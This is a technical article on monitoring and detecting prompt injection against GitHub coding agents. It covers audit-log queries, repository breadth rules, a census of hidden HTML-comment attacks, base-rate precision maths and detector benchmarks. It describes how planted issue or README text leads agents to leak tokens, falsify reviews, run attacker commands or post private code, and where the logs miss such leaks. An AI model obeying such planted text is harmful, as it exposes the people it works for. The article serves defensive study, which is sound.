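Noma reported the attack to GitHub before publishing it, and GitHub knew it would be published. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not responded to questions from the news site The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. MCP Directory found no code fix, public statement or CVE entry that month.

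Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that no attack of this kind had been confirmed outside the demonstration by 7 September 2026. This is limited reassurance, because a successful attack would leave only a comment that looks like the workflow's other replies. An organisation that does not record which repositories its agents read would notice the attack only if someone recognised the private text in the comment.

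## Repository enumeration in GitHub's audit logs

An organisation can use GitHub's audit log to find out which repositories its agents read, if it has turned on the relevant parts of the log. Security teams already search the log for outsiders who copy private code. *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (July 2026), published by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes several overlapping campaigns against corporate GitHub organisations. Datadog attributes the campaigns to people running scraping tools, not to hijacked agents, but its methods are a useful starting point for monitoring agents.

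### Dormant accounts and stolen tokens

The broadest activity came from what Datadog calls "ghost" accounts. These were two to five years old and had sat unused until someone revived them to send API requests. An older account looks more legitimate than one that starts scraping in its first week. Datadog has confirmed more than 50 of these accounts since it began monitoring in October 2025. They were often active across many organisations for one to three weeks and then stopped.

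Most of the accounts' requests went to GitHub's GraphQL interface, which suits bulk queries because a single request can retrieve data on many repositories and users. The accounts also listed organisations' repositories, users' followers and the projects users had starred. With this information, an operator can map a company's public projects and the people who work on them without access to private data.

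Listing public data causes no failed logins because GitHub doesn't require a login to see it. The server returns status code 200 (success), so an alarm that counts refused requests won't go off. Each request also resembles ordinary use of the API. The campaigns stood out only in aggregate, as groups of accounts that used the same tools and acted in coordination across companies.

Another campaign, between late December 2025 and early January 2026, used tokens stolen from real GitHub users. Dozens of these users' accounts sent requests to a single organisation within a few minutes and tried, but failed, to reach commits in private repositories.

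Datadog says scanning rarely led to confirmed access, but it describes one case in which two accounts got into an organisation's private repository using a tool that identified itself as `repo-dumper`. The audit log recorded clones (complete copies of the repository) and API requests to private paths. Datadog already knew both accounts from earlier failed attempts, so an alert on their names would have flagged the access.

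### Datadog's three queries

Most of the enumeration targets public resources and succeeds, so Datadog advises defenders to focus on successful access to private resources. Organisations lose data through this kind of access, and GitHub records more about it, including the IP address, account and token type. Datadog's three queries cover different ways of exfiltrating code.

| Condition | API requests | Clones | ZIP downloads |
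|---|---|---|---|
| Action | `api.request` | `git.clone` | `repo.download_zip` |
| Status | `status_code` starts with 2 | No condition | No condition |
| Visibility | `public_repo` is false | `repository_public` is false | `public_repo` is false |
| Token type | OAuth, classic or fine-grained | OAuth, classic or fine-grained | OAuth, classic or fine-grained |

The status condition keeps only successful requests, so it would discard the failed probes of the stolen-token campaign. Those probes are worth a separate search because the `repo-dumper` accounts also made failed requests before successful ones.

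The visibility condition excludes public data, which includes nearly all of the ghost accounts' activity. Clone events use a different field name from the other two event types, so a team that copied the condition from one query to another could miss every clone.

The token condition keeps only events from personal access tokens and OAuth tokens, which an application receives when a user authorises it. This excludes people reading code in a browser. It also excludes GitHub Apps, which are integrations with their own identity, so a team whose agents run as GitHub Apps would have to add that token type to the condition.

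If the organisation records API requests, the first query should find an injected agent (one following planted instructions) when it reads a private file. It will also return every legitimate read of a private file by any agent, script or build job with such a token. Datadog offers the queries as a starting point for an investigation, not as finished alarms, and reports neither recall nor a false positive rate.

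Datadog suggests narrowing the results by learning which user agents are normal in the organisation. A user agent is the name a program sends in its requests to identify itself. Some scrapers used revealing names such as `GitHub-Company-Scraper`, while others were disguised as analytics tools. Datadog warns that employees' own custom or AI-written tools may have similar names.

### Rules for bulk cloning and unusual addresses

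Google Cloud publishes a more selective rule for its security platform. It raises an alarm when a user grants a new personal access token access to an organisation and then clones more than five distinct non-public repositories, all within 30 minutes. The rule's author based it on intelligence about a group that took over developers' accounts, created tokens and cloned every repository they could access. He confirmed that the logic works by creating a token and cloning six private repositories, which triggered the alarm. This test does not estimate recall.

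In the same article's example of a false alarm, an engineer with a new laptop creates a token and clones the repositories they work on. To exclude such cases, the author added a condition that the requests come from a known VPN service, because the attackers had used VPNs. A reader pointed out that GitHub leaves IP addresses out of the audit log by default, so the organisation has to enable them first. The rule also starts from an event that GitHub records only for fine-grained tokens, so a thief with a classic token would not trigger it.

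Elastic's *Github Activity on a Private Repository from an Unusual IP* (2025) uses recent history instead of a count. The rule flags a clone of a private repository, or a push to one, when the combination of IP address and repository has not appeared in the previous seven days. A developer at a familiar address can therefore trigger it by cloning a repository for the first time or returning to an old project after a two-week holiday. Elastic, which updated the rule in September 2026, gives it low severity and tags it "Noise: High", but doesn't publish a false positive rate.

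Both rules depend on Git operations such as cloning. An agent that reads files through GitHub's MCP server makes API requests instead, so neither rule would have detected the private reads in the Pacman session. A team could apply the same logic to API requests, but it would need to change the parts written on the assumption that the actor is a thief.

### How an injected agent differs from a token thief

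Many clues to a stolen token disappear when the attacker acts through somebody else's agent.

| | Token thief | Injected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A real user's account | The account it always uses |
| Program | Often an unfamiliar scraper | Its usual software |
| Network address | Often a VPN or an unfamiliar hosting provider | Its usual address |
| Token | Stolen or newly created | The token it already had |
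| Repositories read | Often many | Few or many |
| After the private read | The thief has the data | The agent still has to send the data out |

Google's VPN condition would exclude most injected agents, and Datadog's advice to look for strange user agents would not help either. A monitor can still look for enumeration of many repositories, access to unfamiliar ones, and reads followed by publishing.

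The order of events in the log is more useful for detecting an injected agent than for detecting a thief. A thief who clones a private repository already has the code and has no reason to post it on GitHub. An attacker who can only plant text in an issue cannot see what the agent reads, so in this kind of attack the agent has to publish it. A monitor can prevent the leak at any point before that write.

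### Measuring breadth and novelty

Breadth is the number of distinct repositories the agent reads in a session. An agent that opens forty files in one repository has a breadth of one.

Novelty is the share of those repositories that are unfamiliar (neither named in the task nor read before):

*unfamiliar share = unfamiliar repositories read ÷ distinct repositories read*

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository named `billing`. The agent reads `billing`, two repositories it used last week, and one that is new to it. Its breadth is 4 and its unfamiliar share is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

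Now suppose the agent receives the same request, but an issue in `billing` contains planted instructions. The agent reads `billing`, the two repositories from last week and nine it has never opened. Its breadth is 12 and its unfamiliar share is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.

A monitor needs both the number of repositories an agent reads and the share that are unfamiliar. The share alone is misleading in a small session, because it is 100% when an agent reads only one repository and that repository is new, while the count alone would flag an agent that regularly works across a dozen services. One possible rule borrows Google's limit and raises an alarm if the agent reads more than five repositories and at least half are unfamiliar. The table applies this rule to these two sessions and three other invented cases.

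| Session | Distinct repositories | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar share | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug fix | 4 | 1 | 25% | No |
| Broad injected session | 12 | 9 | 75% | **Yes** |
| Narrow leak | 2 | 1 | 50% | No |
| Slow leak, in each of nine sessions | 2 | 1 | 50% | No |
| Audit of the whole organisation | 200 | 140 | 70% | **Yes** |

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A leak that involves few repositories or spreads its reads over many sessions stays below the threshold. In GitLost, the agent took README files from only two repositories. The number of repositories read is a poor guide to the damage, because one private file can be enough to cause serious harm.

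Lowering the limit so that any unfamiliar repository raises an alarm would catch the narrow leak, but it would also flag the ordinary bug fix. A new employee's agent would trigger the alarm constantly, because nearly every repository is unfamiliar at first.

A longer window helps detect the slow leak. If the nine sessions all start from the same familiar repository and each adds a different new one, the total is 10 repositories, 9 of them unfamiliar, which exceeds both limits. But nine ordinary bug fixes that share the same three familiar repositories and each add a different new one total 12 repositories, 9 of them unfamiliar, and these counts are the same as in the broad injected session.

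The audit is legitimate but looks more suspicious than the attack. A security team might ask an agent to check all 200 of the company's repositories for an outdated library when the agent has previously read only 60 of them. Raising the limit above 200 would prevent this false alarm, but the monitor would then miss the broad injected session too. The audit log doesn't contain the request, but a monitor with access to it could interpret "all repositories" as naming each one, which would reduce the unfamiliar share to zero.

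Separate limits for each agent would help, since reading 200 repositories is normal for an auditing agent but very unusual for one that answers bug reports. The monitor should add repositories to an agent's history only after the session has passed its checks. Otherwise, a read the monitor missed would make the next read of the same repository look familiar.

The order of the calls separates these cases better than any limit on breadth. An audit that ends with a private report gives no reason for an alarm because it makes no public write. The narrow leak ends with a public write, so a rule that looks for a public write after a read from an unfamiliar private repository would flag it, even though the agent read only two repositories. That rule would also stop a support agent that consults a new private repository before it answers a customer in public. Reviewers can then use breadth and novelty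 to decide which held writes to examine first.

### Which reads and writes the log records

A monitor needs to see both the private read and the public write to check their order. The table combines GitHub's list of audit events for organisations with *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, the French edition of its list for enterprises.

| Step | Event | Does the event include the repository's visibility? |
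|---|---|---|
| Read a file through the API | `api.request`, if enabled | Yes |
| Clone a repository or fetch changes | `git.clone` or `git.fetch` | Yes |
| Download a repository as a ZIP file | `repo.download_zip` | Yes |
| Push a commit | `git.push` | Yes |
| Open a pull request | `pull_request.create` | No |
| Add a review comment to a pull request | `pull_request_review_comment.create` | No |
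| Open an issue | **None** | |
| Comment on an issue | **None** | |
| Publish a gist | **None** | |
| Create a repository | `repo.create` | Yes |
| Make a private repository public | `repo.access` | Yes |

GitHub's audit log has events for editing, deleting and pinning an issue comment, but none for posting one. GitLost leaked its data by posting an issue comment. An organisation attacked this way could find the read of its private repository in the log, but not the comment that made the data public.

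Webhooks can fill this gap. GitHub sends these messages to an organisation's server when chosen events occur, and suggests them as an alternative to the audit log for some purposes. They can report new issues and comments, which a monitor can then match with reads of private repositories in the log.

The private read is also easy to miss. An agent's API call leaves an `api.request` event only if an enterprise owner has enabled these events. GitHub doesn't show them in its own interface and only streams them to an outside system, such as the company's log store. The stream includes only "security relevant endpoints", according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, so a team should run its agents' usual calls and check that they appear before relying on the log. Records of clones and fetches are available through GitHub's API for seven days, or for longer if the company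 streams them.

Requests for public data are harder to trace. GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) announced that the stream would omit API requests to public repositories. Datadog still describes a great deal of traffic aimed at public data. The two accounts may be compatible, because the common routes Datadog lists lead to organisations, users and the GraphQL interface, not to individual repositories. Because of the omission, the log may not show when an agent read a stranger's issue in a public repository, and such an issue can contain a prompt injection.

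GraphQL also makes repositories harder to count. One request can cover many repositories, so a monitor that counted requests would seriously underestimate how many a GraphQL session covered. The request's URL identifies only the GraphQL endpoint, but the `api.request` event has a field for the request body, where a monitor could look for repository names if GitHub fills it in.

Pull request events don't include the repository's visibility, so the monitor needs its own list of public repositories. It can keep this list up to date from the `repo.create` and `repo.access` events. GitHub lists the transport protocol among the fields of `git.push`, so this event may not cover commits an agent makes through the API.

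An organisation's log also omits events outside the organisation. If an agent reads a company's private code and then posts it on an unrelated open-source project, the company's log may contain only the read. Enterprises with managed users, whose accounts the company controls, have a log that includes the users' own events as well.

### How the log marks agents

GitHub marks some of these events as the work of an agent. It introduced the markings in a preview and made them generally available in February 2026. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* describes three features:

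- `actor_is_agent` shows that an agent performed the action.
- `user` and `user_id` identify the person on whose behalf it acted.
- `agent_session.task` records when a session starts, finishes or fails.

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an event that results from an agent session has an `agent_session_id` that links it to that session. Enterprise owners can filter the log for Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant, to see its activity over the last 180 days.

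These markings should make it easy to link a private read and a public write to the same session, but they may not cover both. GitHub announced that every log entry would include `actor_is_agent`. In the published lists, the field appears for opening a pull request and adding a review comment, but not for `git.clone`, `git.push` or `api.request`. If the lists are accurate, the log can be used to identify an agent's pull request but not the private read before it.

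A monitor would then have to connect the two events by account, token and time. Most events include a hash of the token, which lets a monitor recognise the same token without learning it. If the agent has its own token, the monitor can treat a run of events with the same hash and no long pause as one session. If the agent shares a developer's token, the developer could open a private file at 10:00 and the agent could post a comment at 10:05, and both actions would look like part of one session. The markings probably don't help with a desktop agent that uses a developer's personal token, because GitHub receives only the developer's credential.

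*Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, an article by the security company Cantina, notes that the log also leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot on their own computers. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (July 2026) announced a separate way for companies to receive the prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions. The preview covers Copilot's command-line tool, several code editors and agents that run on GitHub's servers. It is open to enterprises with managed users and to those that keep their GitHub data in a chosen region.

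A monitor can use this stream to compare the repositories an agent reads with the task its user set, and so distinguish a requested audit from an unexplained search. The monitor still has to group the records into sessions, because GitHub's description of them lists the user, the time and the text of each request or response, but no session identifier. GitHub also cuts the text where a record would exceed one megabyte, so part of a long private file may be missing. For agents other than Copilot, a company has to collect the same information from the harness or a gateway.

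## Hidden instructions on GitHub and the rate of false alarms

A monitor's precision depends on how common attacks are. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the first large count of them on GitHub. In a census published in November, Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

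### How the census found its attacks

The hidden text was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer who opens an issue on the website doesn't see these comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them along with the rest of the issue.

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million comments and older items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. The archive is incomplete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers collected themselves.

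They then narrowed the items down in five steps:

1. A program extracted the hidden text and discarded markers left by known bots.
2. A fast language model screened what remained, with instructions to flag an item when unsure.
3. A stronger model re-examined the flagged items with more context, such as the repository's name.
4. The researchers removed text that GitHub had copied from a repository's own issue or pull request template.
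5. They reviewed every remaining item by hand.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Everything collected | 142,716,078 |
| After extracting hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| After the fast model | 34,448 |
| After the stronger model | 13,141 |
| After the template check | 5,251 |
| After manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Some projects put hidden requests to agents in their templates, and GitHub copies these into every new issue or pull request. Without the check, one project's policy would look like the same instruction written by hundreds of different users.

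Most of the 2,281 findings are harmless. In 1,519, projects send messages to their own agents, for example to claim an issue so that other agents leave it alone. Another 374 influence what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews, and 345 restrict agents or ask them to identify themselves. Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack only if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests.

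### Goals and targets of the 43 attacks

The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets such as the tokens available to the agent. In 16 others, the attacker wanted the agent to do an extra task. Eleven of these came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories and told any agent working on it to promote the account first. The remaining eight tried to falsify an agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that an issue had already passed review.

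Many attackers chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine used the names of that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow files. Repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic received 19 of the attacks.

One example from July 2026 looked like an ordinary bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. It contained a hidden instruction, meant for the agent that finds duplicate issues, to copy the workflow's GitHub token to a place where a later step might expose it.

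None of the examples in the census is an instruction to copy files from a private repository to a public page, as happened in the Pacman session and GitLost. Some are instructions to send secrets directly to an outside server with a shell command. A monitor that checks only GitHub API calls would miss these transfers, so it would also need the agent's trace.

Some of these attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway because such services can receive real secrets. Flagging new accounts would have caught few of the attackers, since the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack and only two were less than a month old.

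On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that reads old issues can therefore come across an attack months after it appeared.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline to see whether they would work. They gave each of five models the item's title and raw text and a short description of the job the targeted agent would have. The models could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were dummies that only recorded the request.

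Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. These were four of the eight attempts to falsify a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Small, fast models are a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue, so text from strangers is most likely to reach the kind of model that did worst in this test.

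Opus gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, and Sonnet gave none in 16. This stopped the attack in those runs but also left the legitimate task unfinished.

No model complied once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This result is nearly true by definition, because they counted an action as compliance only if the same model did not take it when the comments were missing. Removing the comments also deletes the messages that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's members.

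The replay is only a rough guide to what would happen in practice. Each model responded once per item, so the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. The real agents also have their own prompts and safeguards, which could make them easier or harder to mislead.

### How many of the alarms were false

Before settling on hidden text, Nakibly and Babo searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then excluded text by repository owners and AI review tools, which left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match a phrase, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software designed to catch or clean up such text. Many people on GitHub discuss prompt injection, and they use the same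 phrases as people who attempt it.

The language models in the census also raised mostly false alarms. After the template check, 1,019 items were labeled "attack", and manual review confirmed 32 of them, a precision of 3.1%. Of the others, 830 were not findings, 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, and 56 influenced or restricted an agent without attacking it. The models had also given 11 real attacks a different label, so the recall of the "attack" label was at most 32 out of 43, or 74%. It may be lower, because nobody knows how many attacks the models discarded earlier.

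These models wrongly labelled 987 of 142.7 million items as attacks, a false positive rate of about 0.0007%. Their precision was still low because there were so few attacks.

False alarms may become more common even if attacks do not. Between June and September 2026, projects' hidden messages to their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend. A detector that mistakes the projects' messages for attacks, as these models did 101 times, will have more opportunities to do so.

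### Precision depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of all examined items that are attacks. To find the number of true alarms, multiply the number of items by the base rate and then by the detector's recall. To find the number of false alarms, multiply the number of harmless items by the false positive rate. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and the total number of items cancels out:

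*precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)*

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 142,700 false alarms on the 142.7 million items in the census. It could raise at most 43 true alarms, so even with perfect recall only about one alarm in 3,300 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm per 3.3 million items.

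This detector's precision would stay low even if the census missed most attacks. If Nakibly and Babo found only one attack in a hundred, the true number would be 4,300, and the precision would be about 3%.

Researchers can overlook the problem because attacks make up a far larger share of their test sets than of real traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested had a recall of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. The formula gives it a precision of 80% if half of all sessions are attacks. At a base rate of 2% its precision is 7.6%, and at 0.1% it is 0.4%.

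More accurate detectors have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision falls from 89.3% to 7% when the number of harmless inputs per injection rises from nine to 999. *PromptShield* (2025) had already argued that this problem makes a low false positive rate more important than catching every attack.

The average base rate can be misleading for a particular project, because attackers prefer prominent targets. The census lists four attacks on Gemini CLI between March and August 2026, numbered from 21573 to 28901. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests together, so the four attacks fell among roughly 7,300 items, or about one in 1,800. Starting and ending the count at an attack exaggerates the rate somewhat, but the rate is still hundreds of times the average. The table shows what a detector with perfect recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would achieve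 in different places.

| Items examined | Attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments in the census | 43 | About 142,700 | 0.03% |
| Gemini CLI, March to August 2026 | 4 | About 7 | About 35% |
| READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories | 4 | About 2,000 | 0.2% |

The maintainers of Gemini CLI could reasonably check every alarm from such a detector. Most other projects would see nothing but false ones.

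### Reading documentation from an unfamiliar repository

Developers' agents constantly read the READMEs of unfamiliar repositories, for example to learn how a library works, so a monitor that flagged every such read would raise many false alarms.

Nakibly and Babo scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found attacks in four. Two of the four were renamed copies of the others, so there were only two different attacks. One was an instruction to language models to buy a digital token. The other was an instruction to coding agents to carry out a long download and training procedure without asking the user for confirmation. Neither attack tried to obtain private data. The researchers found no attacks in 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in October 2026.

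READMEs are probably safer than issues because strangers cannot edit them. A hidden attack in a README generally requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users.

An alarm every time an agent reads a GitHub README would flag all the attacks that arrive this way, but also every harmless read. Recall and the false positive rate would both be 100%, so the share of alarms that are real would equal the base rate, about one in 500,000. This assumes that agents are equally likely to read any of the two million READMEs. An attacker may lead an agent to a particular repository, so a read deserves more attention if a stranger's text suggested it than if the user did.

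Scanning the README's text would reduce the number of alarms, but many scanners do poorly on READMEs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested published injection detectors on passages from harmless GitHub READMEs. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the passages and ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8%. Formatting such as tables, badges and links caused many of the false alarms. After Liu removed it, the rates fell to 5.6% and 4.2%. Two other detectors flagged every passage, so Liu left them out of the comparison.

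Some newer detectors are much better. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1% of a mixture of READMEs, business emails and web pages. The table above uses this false positive rate, which gives 2,000 false alarms and at most four real ones. If the rate for READMEs alone is similar, there would be more than 2,000 false alarms, because a long README contains several passages and each can raise an alarm.

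Other documents that agents read may be more dangerous than READMEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on Ox Security's study of software components published online. Of the agent skills (packaged instructions for agents) that the company had flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related attack. That figure leaves out the skills that raised no suspicion, so it isn't a base rate, but it is a reason not to apply the README figure to everything an agent reads.

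### Instructions in plain sight

The census covers only hidden text, so it would not have counted the issue from the Pacman session, where the instructions were visible. The number of attacks on GitHub is therefore higher than 43, but nobody has measured how much higher.

In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack that needs no hidden text. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a repository whose README contains normal-looking setup instructions. When the agent follows them, the software fails and displays a command to fix the problem. The agent runs this command, which fetches a program from the attacker and starts it. The attacker can then control the developer's computer with the developer's permissions.

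The repository contains no malicious code, so neither a code review nor a scan of its files would reveal the attack. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* also stresses that Claude Code, the agent in the demonstration, was following what looked like legitimate installation steps. A detector that looks for suspicious wording would find little in such a README, and one that flagged every README with setup commands would flag a large share of software projects.

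Malicious instructions in a visible file have also been found outside demonstrations. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file, which gives instructions to coding agents, on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. In Forever's tests, which mostly used a harmless substitute for the package, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts.

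That is far above the 19% for the weakest model in the census replay, but the two figures are hard to compare. Codex is supposed to follow an AGENTS.md in a folder it trusts, whereas an agent that sorts issues has no reason to obey text hidden in one. Forever also reports that Codex refuses a short request to install the package, and that the file's length and dull tone help the attack succeed.

### Later calls that make the read suspicious

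A documentation read becomes useful evidence when the agent's next calls are common after an attack and rare otherwise. The precision formula can be rearranged to show how much each call adds:

*odds of an attack after the call = odds before the call × (recall ÷ false positive rate)*

For a given API call, recall is the share of attacked sessions in which it occurs, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions in which it occurs. Suppose the odds of an attack after the agent reads a README are 1 to 500,000, and a certain later call occurs in 90% of attacked sessions but only 0.1% of harmless ones. The call multiplies the odds by 900, raising them to about 1 to 560. A second call with the same rates would multiply them by 900 again, to about 1.6 to 1, so around 62% of alarms raised after both calls would be real.

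This calculation treats the two calls as independent. But they often belong to the same harmless job, such as checking private code and then reporting a bug, so the second call usually adds less evidence than the first.

The calls below are candidates for such a rule. Nobody has published how often each call follows a documentation read, so for each one the table gives the harmless explanation a monitor would need to rule out.

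| Call after the documentation read | Harmless explanation | Where a monitor can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a private repository that the task does not name | That repository uses the same library | Trace, gateway or audit log |
| Writes to a public page after a private read | The agent is reporting a bug | Trace or gateway; the audit log misses some writes |
| Runs a setup command from the documentation | The user wants to install the software | Trace |
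| Reads keys or environment variables | The software needs them to run | Trace |
| Sends data to an address that only the documentation mentions | The software uses an online service | Trace or network log |
| Changes the agent's own settings | The user asked for the change | Trace |

The setup command is the weakest of these signals because, when the user has asked the agent to get the software running, the agent will run it in almost every harmless session as well as in an attack. What the command does is more informative. Help Net Security reports that 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will actually execute, because its text may not reveal that it downloads and runs another program.

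A monitor also has to act before that program starts. Once attackers control the computer, they can use the developer's token to read private repositories without making the agent call any tool. The agent's trace would then show nothing further, so the defender would have to look for signs of a stolen token in the audit log.

For leaks through GitHub, the best candidate to flag is a documentation read followed by a read from a private repository outside the task, and then a public write. There is more reason to hold that write if the destination came from the documentation rather than the user. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) supports this kind of selective checking, since examining only the highest-stakes decisions can raise the base rate among the cases examined. Few sessions that begin with a stranger's README reach such a write, so a reviewer would have far fewer cases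 to check.

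## Detecting attacks from tool-call logs: metadata against content

People wrote the rules discussed so far, from the one-repository limit to the hold on public writes after a private read, but a program can also learn rules from sessions already labelled as harmless or attacked. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) compared detectors that used only the metadata of each call, such as the tool's name, with detectors that used its content, meaning the text of the arguments and the response. The comparison matters for deciding what to log, because GitHub's audit log generally leaves out responses and OpenAI advises teams to keep as little sensitive content as possible.

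### Sessions as graphs

Zavrak turned each session into a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge connects each call to the next, and another connects two calls when text from the earlier response reappears in the later call's arguments. In a leak through GitHub, the second kind could connect the call that reads a private file to the call that publishes it in a comment. But the program skips responses longer than 1,000 characters, so a private file of more than a few paragraphs would produce no such edge.

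The detectors received one of two descriptions of each call:

| | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Its name | Not included |
| Arguments | One number, computed from a hash | An embedding |
| Response | Its length | An embedding |

A hash turns a text into a number that doesn't depend on its meaning, so two similar repository names get unrelated numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 here) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak embedded only the first 512 characters of each text, so a detector of this kind would miss private text further down in a long comment.

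Some of the detectors were graph neural networks, which mix each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Others ignored the edges. One of these was XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. Both kinds reduced a session to the average and maximum of each number across its calls before classifying it.

Most of the results come from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark built from 80 tasks with calendars, files, databases, web searches and similar tools. Its test software staged each attack by overwriting a call's arguments, its response, or both. Zavrak used 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from this benchmark. The second dataset, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), contributed 502 safe and 497 unsafe sessions, with a pool of more than 2,000 tools. A language model wrote the *ATBench* sessions, including the tools' responses.

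### AUROC with and without content

Each detector gives a session a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC, the area under that curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

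| Detector | Features | Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a graph neural network | Metadata | RAS-Eval | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | RAS-Eval | 0.917 |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | RAS-Eval | 0.896 |
| XGBoost | Content | RAS-Eval | **0.975** |
| XGBoost | Content | ATBench | 0.758 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | ATBench | 0.762 |
| Random forest, another combination of decision trees | Content | ATBench | 0.784 |

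Given one attacked and one harmless session, GraphSAGE ranked them correctly about 64% of the time with metadata and 92% with content. The graph contributed little, since a neural network that ignored the edges did almost as well and XGBoost did better.

Zavrak concludes that metadata is insufficient for any type of detector. The results support this only for the neural networks, because Zavrak tested XGBoost and the other simple methods only on content. The metadata score also varied widely across the three runs (standard deviation 0.106).

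The scores are lower on ATBench partly because its labels record whether the agent acted safely, not whether it was attacked. Li and colleagues label a session safe if the agent saw a planted instruction and refused it, and unsafe if the agent did harm through its own mistake, without any attacker. RAS-Eval counts every session that the test software tampered with as attacked, even if the attack failed. Zavrak treats the two kinds of label as equivalent. Li and colleagues also built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, so the subject of a session is a poor clue to its label.

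ATBench was difficult for large language models too. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score in Li and colleagues' tests, identified 87.1% of the unsafe sessions. Its published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

### How a random split inflated the metadata score

A detector's score depends on how researchers divide the data between training and testing. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both parts. With this split, one of Zavrak's graph neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.898 with metadata. When Zavrak kept all sessions of a task in the same part, the network's AUROC fell to 0.640. With content, its AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.891.

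Zavrak's explanation is that the metadata detector had learned to recognise tasks by the tools they use. This may have helped because Fu and colleagues wrote two attacks for each tool and used every combination, so a task with *n* tools has up to 2^(2*n*) − 1 attacked sessions. That is up to 3 for a task with one tool and 63 for a task with three. Each task has at most eight harmless sessions, one for each model. A detector that recognises a three-tool task can therefore label any session of it "attacked" and usually be right.

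Even when each task's sessions are kept together, a content detector could score well by recognising attack text it saw in training. Fu and colleagues reused 58 groups of attack text across all 3,802 attacks, so two tasks that share a tool can contain the same planted text, one in training and the other in testing. Zavrak did not test for this, which would require also keeping all sessions with the same attack text together.

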